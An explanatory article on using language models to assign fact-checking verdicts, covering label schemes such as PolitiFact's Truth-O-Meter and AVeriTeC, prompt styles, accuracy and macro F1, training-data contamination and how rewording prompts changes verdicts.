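# Prompting language models to label claims true or false: accuracy, faithful reasoning and calibrated confidence

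## Claims, verdict labels and prompts

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public statement is true. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, do it by hand, and a single claim can take them hours or days. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given, can attempt part of the job in seconds without being trained specifically for it. A user types in a claim and a list of permitted labels ("true", "false", "half true", "not enough information"), and the model writes back one of them. If asked, it also gives reasons and a percentage for how sure it is. The reasons may not be what produced the label, and the percentage may not be calibrated, meaning that it may not match how often such labels are correct.

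Picking the label is only one step of fact-checking. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes a process of choosing a claim that is worth checking and can be checked, searching for evidence, reaching a verdict, and writing a justification that readers can follow. "I woke up at 7 am today" can't be checked because nobody can collect evidence on it. The survey's main example is Donald Trump's statement in a 2020 debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs while Obama and Biden had brought back "nothing". To judge it, a journalist has to find job figures for two presidencies and decide which month to count from. PolitiFact rated the claim False, because it found a gain of about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic and 916,000 under Obama, counting from the recovery after the Great Recession.

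In this research, a claim is a statement that someone can check against facts, and a verdict label is a category from a fixed list. Experiments on language models usually start from claims that journalists have already picked.

### Three label schemes

Datasets differ in their verdict labels and in where their claims come from. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 short claims, which annotators wrote by taking facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them, for instance by negating a sentence or swapping one person for another. Annotators then labelled each claim against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages, without knowing which sentence it came from. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) argued that such purpose-made claims are unlike the ones journalists check. For *AVeriTeC*, they collected 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and had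 annotators gather evidence for each from the web.

PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale, the Truth-O-Meter, which Adair (2013) set out in *Principles of PolitiFact*. Much of the research on political claims uses this scale. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, turned 12,836 PolitiFact statements into the LIAR dataset.

| Scheme | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Supported | The chosen Wikipedia sentences give strong reason to believe the claim |
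| | Refuted | The chosen sentences give stronger reason to believe the claim false |
| | Not enough information | Nothing in Wikipedia settles the claim either way |
| AVeriTeC | Supported | The evidence backs the claim |
| | Refuted | The evidence contradicts the claim |
| | Not enough evidence | No suitable evidence turns up, or some part of the claim stays open |
| | Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | Sources disagree, or the claim misleads without being plainly refuted |
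| PolitiFact | True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| | Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarifying or adding to |
| | Half true | Accurate in part, but omits important details or lacks context |
| | Mostly false | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts |
| | False | Not accurate |
| | Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

A fact-checker who labels a claim "half true" is judging the claim itself, and may have all the relevant evidence. "Not enough information" describes the evidence, so a claim with that label may be completely true. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example "Alice has never lost an election", where the record shows that Alice has only ever run unopposed. No evidence is missing, but the claim is misleading even though it is accurate, so they classify it as cherry-picking. This label, the fourth in their scheme, also covers cases where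 sources contradict each other, which somewhat blurs the distinction between judging the claim and describing the evidence.

A verdict can also be about the world or about a text, and the two verdicts can differ. Given the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a Wikipedia sentence calling her a Colombian singer, Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to choose "not enough information". People can hold two citizenships, the sentence does not rule out a Canadian one, and annotators were not to use their own knowledge of the world. Schlichtkrull and colleagues use the same claim in their guidelines but allow "refuted". They reason that so much has been written about Shakira that any Canadian connection would have surfaced. Each label is correct under its own guidelines. Guo and colleagues often prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems never assess whether their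 evidence is reliable, so they can establish only support.

Converting verdicts from one labelling scheme to another loses information. PolitiFact has no label for missing evidence, and Adair places the burden of proof on whoever made the statement. Many fact-checkers accordingly rate unsupported claims false, whereas AVeriTeC's annotators were told to relabel such claims "not enough evidence" unless the evidence made the claim unlikely. The schemes also treat compound claims differently. Under AVeriTeC's rules, a claim with one refuted part and one unsettled part counts as refuted. PolitiFact's editors consider the parts and then rate the claim's overall accuracy, so a partly wrong claim can receive a rating in the middle of the scale.

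PolitiFact has also changed its rating scale over the years. In 2011 it still called its fourth rating "barely true", the name LIAR still uses. It later renamed the rating "mostly false" but kept the definition. The definition of "half true" changed in substance: in Adair's 2007 version, a half-true statement was "accurate" but lacked details or context, while later versions have "partially accurate". A dataset that runs from 2007 to the present therefore contains verdicts reached under slightly different wordings, but a prompt usually includes only the latest.

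Some researchers merge labels to make the task easier. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) merged "pants on fire" into "false", then reduced the remaining five labels to three and then to two. In the two-label version, they counted "half true" as true. A model that answers "false" to a half-true claim is therefore marked wrong, but would be marked right if "half true" counted as false. A binary accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how the middle labels were counted.

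### One claim, four prompts

A prompt is the text a user gives the model. The plainest kind is zero-shot, with instructions and the claim but no worked examples:

> Label the claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. Claim: Shakira is Canadian.

Published experiments use longer prompts. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on PolitiFact claims. Their zero-shot prompt gave the model the role of a fact-checker, listed the definitions of PolitiFact's six labels plus "not enough information", named the person who made the claim, and included an instruction to pay attention to nuance.

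A few-shot prompt adds a handful of claims with their labels already filled in:

> Label each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. "Fiji's largest island is Kauai": refuted. "Akshay Kumar is an actor": supported. "Shakira is Canadian":

The model continues the pattern in the examples. Its weights don't change, so the examples have no effect once the prompt is gone. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made the method famous in 2020 with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. Before then, researchers normally got labels from a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled cases.

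With a chain-of-thought prompt, the user asks for the reasoning before the label:

> Reason step by step about whether this claim is true. Then, on the last line, label it as supported, refuted or not enough information. Claim: Shakira is Canadian.

Before labeling a claim about Shakira true or false, a model might write that she was born in Colombia, that she holds Colombian citizenship, and that dual citizenship is possible. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, in 2022 by writing worked reasoning into few-shot examples. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could produce similar reasoning without examples. Both groups worked mainly on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, so their results did not settle whether the technique helps with political claims.

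The order of the reasoning and the label matters because a model writes its output from left to right, with each word depending on the words before it. Only reasoning that comes before the label can influence it. Sahitaj and colleagues had their models produce a step-by-step analysis, then the verdict, then a short explanation. DeVerna and colleagues asked for a label and then a justification. In both cases the reader sees a verdict with reasons, and the reasons are usually called a "rationale" whether they come before or after the label.

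An evidence-given prompt supplies a text to judge the claim by:

> Using only the text below, label the claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. Text: Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer. Claim: Shakira is Canadian.

The FEVER label here is "not enough information", but a model could hardly infer that unless the prompt stated the rule about dual citizenship. A prompt can supply evidence, include examples, ask for reasoning, or do any combination of these. The three earlier prompts are closed-book, meaning that the model receives only the claim and has to rely on what it learned in training.

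The label "Not enough information" means different things in the closed-book and evidence-given settings. DeVerna and colleagues told the model in their closed-book prompt to choose it if the model itself lacked the information, and in their evidence-given prompt to choose it if the supplied material had no bearing on the claim. A reader can check the second judgment against the material, but nobody can directly inspect the model's knowledge to check the first.

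When a model answers closed-book, a correct verdict may be recalled from someone else's fact-check. Rothermel, Braun and colleagues (2024) note in *INFACT* that the models they tested had training data reaching into 2023, which probably included many of AVeriTeC's claims and the evidence about them. A model can also make up its evidence. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave ChatGPT a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens, it gave the right label but supported it with a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist.

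How much an evidence-given prompt helps depends heavily on the evidence. When DeVerna and colleagues retrieved summaries of PolitiFact articles for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, its accuracy rose from 27% to 86%. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the task became largely one of finding the right summary and copying its label. Sahitaj and colleagues, by contrast, excluded fact-checking sites from their web searches. The model can also run the searches itself, which He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, call "online" verification. They call it "offline" when someone else supplies the text.

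These distinctions date from models that answered immediately unless told otherwise. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, is trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering, whatever the prompt. DeVerna and colleagues sent the same prompts to standard and reasoning models, so "zero-shot" in their results describes only the prompt. Researchers can measure the effect of reasoning in a standard model by changing one sentence of the prompt. For reasoning models, they usually compare a pair, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, so the result also reflects any other differences in how the two were trained.

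### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of claims that receive the correct label. A model that has learned only which label is most common can still have high accuracy. Macro F1 guards against this by scoring each label separately. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that are correct, and recall is the share of claims belonging to that label that the model labels correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

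If six labels are equally frequent and a model always answers "false", its accuracy is one in six, or 16.7%. For "false", recall is 1 and precision is 1/6, which gives an F1 of 2/7, about 0.29. The other five labels have an F1 of zero, so the macro F1, the average over all six, is about 0.05. A model that picked labels at random would also have 16.7% accuracy, but its macro F1 would be about 0.17 because it would get some claims right under every label.

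Real datasets are rarely so even. On LIAR's test set, Wang got 20.8% by always giving the most common label, and the best classifier, which saw the statement and details about the speaker but no evidence, reached only 27.4%. AVeriTeC is far more lopsided, because journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims. Of the 500 claims in its development set, 305 are refuted, so always answering "refuted" gets 61% accuracy, with a macro F1 of about 0.19. Closed-book prompting of GPT-4o has produced lower accuracy than this constant answer. Rothermel and colleagues got 52.6% with a single prompt and no evidence, and *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists 53.2%.

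Scores for individual labels show where a model goes wrong. In the 2023 tests by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, ChatGPT had an F1 of 0.71 on refuted claims and 0.62 on supported ones, but 0.20 on "not enough evidence" and 0.02 on conflicting evidence, for a macro F1 of 0.39. Neither measure accounts for how bad a mistake is. On PolitiFact's scale, calling a false claim "mostly false" counts against a model as much as calling it "true". When "not enough information" is an option but never the correct answer, as in the study by DeVerna and colleagues, abstaining (declining to commit to a verdict) counts as missing the claim.

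Both measures also treat the human label as correct, but annotators sometimes disagree. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.68 on FEVER and 0.62 on AVeriTeC, using slightly different versions of the statistic. Rothermel and colleagues reviewed 20 AVeriTeC claims for which the answer from their full system, which retrieves evidence, differed from the official label. In more than half, the official label was debatable or the system's answer was a valid alternative. They could clearly attribute the error to the system in only six.

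## Zero-shot verdicts: from prompt to label

To get a zero-shot verdict, the researcher sends a prompt, the model answers, and the researcher extracts the label from the answer. DeVerna and colleagues put their instructions and label definitions in a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message, and sent the claim and its speaker's name as the user's message. They started a new conversation for each claim so that one verdict could not influence the next. They also set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, to zero, so that the model always took the most probable continuation.

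The definitions specify how PolitiFact distinguishes its labels. Given only the labels "half true" and "mostly false", a model would have to guess the boundary between them or recall it from PolitiFact pages in its training data.

### Reading the label

There are three common ways to get from the model's output to a label, and each adds errors of its own.

One method is to skip the written answer and compare the probabilities of the labels directly. This is possible because a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Barone, Romano and colleagues, 2025) defines the verdict as the label y with the highest P(y | C, E), its probability given claim C and evidence E. This method always returns a label from the list, but the researcher has to decide which tokens count toward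 each label. Suppose a model gives "false" a probability of 0.30, "False" 0.05, "true" 0.25 and "True" 0.15. If the researcher counts only the lower-case words, the verdict is "false". If the researcher adds up the spellings, "true" wins by 0.40 to 0.35. The method also favors short labels, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "not" has a probability of 0.2, "enough" after it 0.9 and "information" after that 0.8, the whole label gets only 0.144. Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

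Another way is structured output, in which the software allows only answers that fit a set format, such as one with "label" and "justification" fields. DeVerna and colleagues used it where companies offered it. For the Llama and DeepSeek models and some versions of Gemini, they could only ask for the format in the prompt, and 1,035 of 233,222 answers (0.44%) came back malformed. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, produced 675 of these, about 1.4% of its answers. Enforcing the format in software prevents such errors, but it can hide confusion, because a model that would otherwise have refused, or written that half the claim is right, has to pick a label from the list.

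Researchers also handle malformed answers differently. DeVerna and colleagues repaired them. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, allowed one retry and counted the verdict as wrong if it was still malformed, which affected two to four of the 300 claims for each of their four models.

The last way is to let the model write freely and have a program, a person or another model sort the text afterwards. A program that searches for exact words can easily miss a label when the wording varies. The four-label prompt in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines "Not Enough Evidence" but offers "Not Enough Information" in its final line, so the program had to accept both. Barone and colleagues sorted answers from Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, by hand. They counted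 confident agreement as "true", disagreement as "false" and anything vague as "not enough information". Under that rule a correct but cautious answer counts as an abstention, so Perplexity's score depends partly on its tone.

A language model used to extract the verdict from an answer may judge the claim itself instead. DeVerna and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to repair malformed answers and told it to copy the label unchanged. They checked 109 of the repairs by hand and found no mistakes.

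With a fixed format, a capable model loses at most about one claim in a hundred to these errors. They are too rare to matter in the comparisons below, where scores differ by tens of points, but they could change the order of two systems a point apart. The rule for vague answers can have a much larger effect.

### Fifteen models on PolitiFact claims

DeVerna and colleagues collected 24,611 usable claims from PolitiFact's whole archive from 2007 to October 2024. They ran the standard models on half of the claims and the more expensive reasoning and search models on a quarter. To keep the comparison fair, they dropped the few claims that at least one model failed to answer, and they report their main results on the remaining 6,137. The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

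Each model judged the claims twice, once in its basic form and once with summaries of PolitiFact articles added to the prompt. GPT-3.5 had written the summaries. A search tool then picked the three, six or nine whose meaning was closest to the claim. These are some of the macro F1 scores:

| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
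| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with search | 0.27 | 0.87 |

The nine standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32 closed-book. PolitiFact had rated 1,931 of the 6,137 claims "false", so a program that always answered "false" would be right 31% of the time, with a macro F1 of 0.08. The models had a higher macro F1 than that, but only Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 32%, did as well on accuracy.

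Reasoning helped a little, but not in every case. The largest gain was 0.12, from GPT-4o to o1, though other differences between the two models may explain part of it. OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, gained 0.01 over GPT-4o, and Gemini's thinking version lost 0.03.

Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but lowered the scores of both Gemini models. To find out why, DeVerna and colleagues looked at the links in the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it seems to have hardly used its search results. GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, so much of its gain may come from looking up the official verdict.

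With the summaries, macro F1 rose by 233% on average. This is an average of relative increases, so the same gain in F1 counts for more in models that started low. Llama 3.2 11B had the largest increase, 351%, and ended at 0.66. GPT-4o Search had the smallest, 21%, and ended at 0.92, the best score in the study.

### Copying a verdict or weighing evidence

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, and less by how they reason over it. Their experiment can't separate the two, because they never tested the summaries without PolitiFact's verdict at the end. Removing the verdict from the finished summaries would not have been enough, since GPT-3.5 had it in its input when writing them and was told to focus on the article's main conclusion.

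Several of the results suggest that the models copied the verdict from the summaries. The search tool put the summary of the matching article among the top six for 98% of claims, so the correct label was nearly always in the prompt. With summaries, o1's score rose from 0.38 to 0.91 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.23 to 0.89, which left them almost level. Giving a model nine summaries instead of three made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.84, as one would expect if it copied the verdict when it recognised the right summary and otherwise answered "not enough information". These results don't prove that the models ignored the evidence, but a score of 0.90 doesn't show that they weighed it.

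A fairer test would supply the journalists' evidence and hold back their conclusion. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, come close to this with PrimeFacts, a collection built from 13,106 PolitiFact articles. They removed the sentences that state the verdict and drew short pieces of evidence, which they call premises, from the rest. They did this in three ways. The simplest was to take sentences in which the journalist had linked to a source, word for word. Next they had a language model rewrite those sentences so that they made sense alone. "He took office in 2019", for instance, would become a sentence that names Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the presidency of Ukraine. Finally, they let a model choose premises from anywhere in the article. Six models then judged the claims zero-shot from these premises, with the following macro F1 scores:

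| Evidence in the prompt | Two labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common label) | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Linked sentences, word for word | 0.57–0.68 | 0.21–0.28 |
| Linked sentences, rewritten | 0.61–0.74 | 0.22–0.35 |
| Premises chosen from the whole article | 0.72–0.81 | 0.25–0.42 |

Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, had the best five-label score, 0.42. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, the slightly older Llama 3.2 90B reached 0.84 on six labels, even though six should be harder than five. The verdict in the summaries probably accounts for most of this gap. The two studies also used different samples and prompts, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

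Two annotators read 200 of the premises and found none that revealed the verdict. The true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and since an article has about four premises, perhaps one article in 17 could contain a premise that does. That would not change the scores much. However, the sample came from only one model's output. It also included at most one premise per article, so the annotators never judged whether an article's premises together reveal the verdict.

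The choice of premises alone may also reveal whether the journalist judged the claim true or false, a subtler leak that is harder to rule out. A journalist who has concluded that a claim is false mostly cites facts against it, and the model that chose premises from the whole article was given the claim when it did so. The scores are consistent with this explanation. The models could usually tell true from false, scoring 0.81, but had much more trouble judging how true or how false a claim was.

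Sahitaj and colleagues also didn't run a closed-book condition, so we can't tell how much the premises added to what the models already knew. With the linked sentences taken word for word, the five-label scores are no better than the closed-book scores DeVerna and colleagues found on six labels.

### Why published scores range from chance to 95%

The number of labels explains part of the spread, since a model has fewer ways to be wrong with two than with six. The early closed-book studies, as summarised by DeVerna and colleagues, show this effect. Emma Hoes, Sacha Altay and Juan Bermeo reported in 2023 that GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when they merged the scale into true and false. On the full scale, it was right on 10% of the "true" claims and 47% of the "mostly true" ones. Dorian Quelle and Alexandre Bovet found in 2024 that a Google search improved the two-label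 verdicts, but their six-label results ranged from 0% to 86%. These models are long out of date, and even 70% is only a few points above what answering "false" every time would score on the two-label version of PrimeFacts, where 64% of the claims are on the false side.

Which claims are left out also matters. PrimeFacts drops "half true" claims from its two-label version, which removes the ones that are hardest to label true or false. Sahitaj's 2025 study had kept those claims and counted them as true.

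The figure above 95% comes from medicine. Barone and colleagues built a system that retrieves sentences from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, has the language model Mixtral write a justification from them, and passes everything to a small classifier that picks the label. In their paper "zero-shot" refers to this classifier, DeBERTa, when it has had no training on the dataset in question. Prompting a large language model for a verdict is a separate row in their results. The F1 scores were:

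| Dataset (labels) | Mixtral, prompted | GPT-4o mini, prompted | DeBERTa, zero-shot | DeBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthFC (3) | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| SciFact (3) | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| BioASQ-7b (2) | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled claims added 12 or 13 points on health questions, 7 on scientific claims and 3 on BioASQ-7b. The BioASQ-7b gain is weak evidence because the test set had only 150 claims. The much larger gap between the prompted models and the trained system is hard to interpret. Mixtral's scores are identical to those Barone and colleagues list for their system "without evidence", so that comparison changes both the evidence and the classifier.

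The headline 0.95 is not directly comparable with the paper's baseline for BioASQ-7b, where 82% of the claims are true. The paper lists an F1 of 0.90 for answering "true" every time, but that is the F1 for the label "true" alone, while the paper describes its scores as macro averages. The macro average for the same constant answer would be about 0.45, because the F1 for "false" is zero.

In some datasets, the wording of the claims also helps predict their labels. Usmanova and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on only the words in each claim, with no evidence. On ClimateCheck, a set of social media posts about the climate, it chose the correct label out of three 60% of the time. A language model could pick up similar cues, so a good closed-book score may reflect the way people phrase false claims as well as knowledge of the facts.

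Supplying evidence usually raises a model's score, but poor evidence can lower it. Usmanova and colleagues gave two Llama 3.1 models, from 2024, the same prompt with and without text retrieved by a keyword search. With the retrieved text, the larger model's accuracy rose from 64% to 71% on AVeriTeC but fell from 54% to 35% on ClimateCheck. ClimateCheck's posts use slang and hashtags, while its evidence consists of formal scientific abstracts, so the search often returned off-topic abstracts, and the models tended to answer that there was not enough information. Replacing the retrieved text with evidence that annotators had picked added 14 to 22 points across four datasets.

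### Fact-checks in the training data

A model's training data may include a claim and its official verdict, a problem researchers call contamination. This makes closed-book scores a poor guide to accuracy on claims that nobody has checked yet. It can also affect evidence-given scores, because the model can still draw on its training data alongside the text in the prompt.

A model may have seen a fact-check in training and still be unable to recall it. Most of the PolitiFact articles that DeVerna and colleagues used were online well before the companies trained the models, yet GPT-4o matched the verdict on only 27% of claims. The scores also changed little with the year of the fact-check. If memory had contributed much, the models should have done worse on the newest claims. This is weak evidence, though, because the scores were already too low to fall much further.

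Pavlíček and colleagues removed the evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims and left only passages that annotators had written for other claims on related topics. A model that relied on the supplied passages should decline to give a verdict. Their systems still gave one on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have come from memory and some from a passage that happened to be relevant, so the figures put only a rough limit on how often the systems used memory despite the instruction.

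The usual remedy is to test a model on claims that appeared after its training data ends. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) used claims from fact-checks published from November 2023 onwards, just after GPT-4o's training cutoff in October. It also limited web searches to pages older than the claim, since a search could otherwise return the published verdict. But claims from 2023 and 2024 are new only to models as old as GPT-4o. The same researchers also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, on AVeriTeC, whose claims are even older, so their dates don't rule out that the model saw the verdicts in training.

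None of these studies measures how much of a score comes from memorised fact-checks, but accuracy on new claims is probably somewhat lower than the published figures.

### Models released in 2026

Studies of language models tend to be out of date when they appear. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) found that in 40 such studies, the newest model tested was a median of 281 days old at publication. Iacono picked the studies by hand, so the figure may not hold for the whole field, but fact-checking research shows a similar delay. DeVerna and colleagues tested models released no later than March 2025 and published that November. The models in the PrimeFacts study were about a year old when it came out.

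A model's age affects its accuracy. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports 51% accuracy for GPT-4o and 65% for o3, which OpenAI released about a year later. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model released the same month as o3, got 64%, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Tests of models from 2026 are fewer and mostly small. For example, one test of GPT-5.4 covers 95 claims. None of the 2026 studies described here repeats the closed-book test on thousands of PolitiFact claims, so the macro F1 of 0.1 to 0.3 describes only models from 2024 and early 2025.

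In the most recent results on AVeriTeC, Chen and colleagues tested agents, in which the model plans its own searches and reads the results, on 491 claims from the development set. They gave the agents written guidance drawn from the handbook of fact-checkers at the news agency AFP. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best accuracy in their comparison, 76.9%. GPT-4o, a model two years older, reached 74.8% in the same system. The two results are within each other's margin of error, and GPT-4o had the higher macro F1, 0.50 against 0.48. Without the agent, GPT-4o reached 62.1% from a single zero-shot prompt with evidence, about one point more than always answering "refuted". On this benchmark, the way a system gathers evidence has mattered more than the age of its model.

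Disputed labels may be one reason the newer model gained so little. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 verdicts that counted as errors, and both models attributed 38% of them to a wrong or debatable official label. The researchers advise against drawing conclusions from differences of less than five points.

Pavlíček and colleagues tested four small and mid-sized open-weight models with reasoning switched off, giving them the annotators' evidence mixed with unrelated passages. Qwen 3.5 9B was right on 62% of 300 claims, while Qwen 3.5 27B was right on 52%, mainly because it answered "not enough information" far more often. Both scores are lower than those Chen and colleagues report, but the sample was deliberately harder. Only 35% of its claims were refuted, against about 60% in the full dataset, and the two rarest labels made up nearly a third. In two earlier rounds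 with the usual mix of labels and with retrieved web pages, the 9B model was right on 50 and 39 claims out of 100, whereas always answering "refuted" would have been right on 66 and 60.

Bad evidence is a problem for stronger models too. Usmanova and colleagues repeated their comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, which is much more capable than the Llamas, on small samples of 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims. It also did worse with retrieved text than with the claim alone.

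The highest scores for 2026 models come from a narrower task. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a competition entry that combined several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, to label scientific claims. It scored 96.2% on the development data and 98.2% in one category of the blind test. The competition scored claims in pairs, and the system used the pairing to help choose its answers, which a fact-checker with a single claim could not do. The team also found that the order in which the organisers released the claims revealed the labels, and corrected for it.

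Scores in the official AVeriTeC competition are much lower because its rules are stricter. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), a correct verdict counts only if the evidence behind it also passes a quality threshold, and each system had to finish a claim in under a minute on a machine that the organisers supplied. The 2025 winner scored 0.33, according to the leaderboard in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). Usmanova and colleagues later ran the same system on their own selection of AVeriTeC claims, scored only the verdicts, and got 61%. In 2026 the organisers moved on to claims that combine text with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a winning score of 0.55 under a similar rule. The rise from 0.33 doesn't measure progress on text, because the claims are of a different kind.

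## How the wording of the prompt and the claim changes the verdict

Most published accuracy figures come from a single prompt, so they don't show how many verdicts would change with different wording. A researcher can reword the instruction, or ask whether a claim is false instead of whether it is true. The claim itself can also be worded differently, or come with an appeal to authority, an emotional tone or a remark that the user believes it. Each of these changes sometimes alters the verdict, though none should if the meaning stays the same.

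### Twenty versions of one instruction

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested the effect of rewording the prompt on 1,200 PolitiFact claims, 200 for each of the six labels. Liu wrote 20 prompts meant to be equivalent, ten formal and ten conversational, and ran them on two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. One formal prompt starts "Classify the factual accuracy of the statement", and a conversational one starts "Can you help me check if this statement is true?" Liu set the temperature to zero to keep chance out of the comparison.

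To compare two prompts, Liu measures how often they produce the same label:

> agreement between prompts i and j = (1/N) × Σ 1[pᵢ(x) = pⱼ(x)]

N is the number of claims, pᵢ(x) is the label that prompt i produces for claim x, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. Two prompts that produce the same label for 600 of 1,200 claims have an agreement of 0.5. The formula doesn't use the official labels, so two prompts can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

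Because PolitiFact's labels form a scale, Liu also uses a graded version. Liu converts the labels to scores and averages 1 − |sᵢ(x) − sⱼ(x)| / D over the claims, where D is the distance between the ends of the scale. If the labels are evenly spaced, "true" against "mostly true" counts as 0.8 instead of zero. Liu also compares a prompt's labels with the official ones in this way and calls the result closeness.

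Closeness hardly varied from prompt to prompt. It averaged 0.763 for GPT-4o mini (range 0.755 to 0.770) and 0.709 for Llama (range 0.692 to 0.721). Liu concludes that factual knowledge keeps the models' verdicts stable when the wording changes, and describes a "stubborn consistency" in which they reach the same wrong answer however the question is put.

Llama did barely better than a program that always answers "half true", and with its worst prompt it did slightly worse. If the six labels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and the sample has equal numbers of each, that program is off by 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.3 on average, so its closeness is 0.70. A model that mostly picks labels near the middle of the scale will score about 0.7 with any prompt, even if its choices have nothing to do with whether the claims are true.

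The exact labels were much less stable. Pairs of prompts agreed on 46% to 71% of the claims, and the pair that agreed least labeled about 650 of the 1,200 claims differently. Liu mentions that disagreement above roughly 20% is usually considered a problem among human annotators, and even the pair that agreed most disagreed on 29% of the claims. Only about 30% of the labels were correct.

Liu also points out that agreement varied little between pairs of prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.051 for one model and 0.063 for the other. A low standard deviation shows only that the pairs had similar rates of agreement. It would be zero if every pair agreed on exactly half of the claims.

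The average score was stable even though individual verdicts changed. One prompt may be enough to compare two models' average scores, but someone asking about a single claim could easily get a different label by phrasing the request differently.

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the prompts weren't quite equivalent. Liu's standard prompt keeps PolitiFact's definition of "pants on fire", but some of the rewordings replace "ridiculous" with "very misleading". The prompts also offered a seventh label, "no verdict", and Liu doesn't explain how that label was scored.

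Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, made smaller changes and tested them on more models. They gave 16 fairly small open models simple statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were true, some were false, and some were about invented things that no model could have learned about, such as a city called Staakess. Each model had to pick a numbered option, and the researchers read its verdict from the probabilities it gave the numbers. Two of the options made no sense. If a model put most of its probability on those, or on anything else outside the real answers, the researchers counted it as abstaining.

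One study compared three versions of the instruction. One used "correct" and "incorrect", another used "true" and "false", and the last kept the original words but shuffled the numbers attached to the options. Some of these changes made a large difference to the scores, especially for the Qwen models. Shuffling the numbers tended to lower the chat-tuned models' scores on statements about cities. Since shuffling doesn't change what any option means, the models most likely pick certain numbers or positions too often. A model that picks "2" too often will label too many statements false when "2" stands for false. The models did tend to overuse one label, which was "false" for the chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B.

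### Asking whether a claim is true or false

If a claim is plainly true or plainly false, a model should give opposite answers to "Is this true?" and "Is this false?", but models don't always do so. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and whether an albatross is not an organism. Answering "no" to both questions isn't necessarily a mistake, because a half-true claim is neither true nor false, and a model without enough information shouldn't say yes to either.

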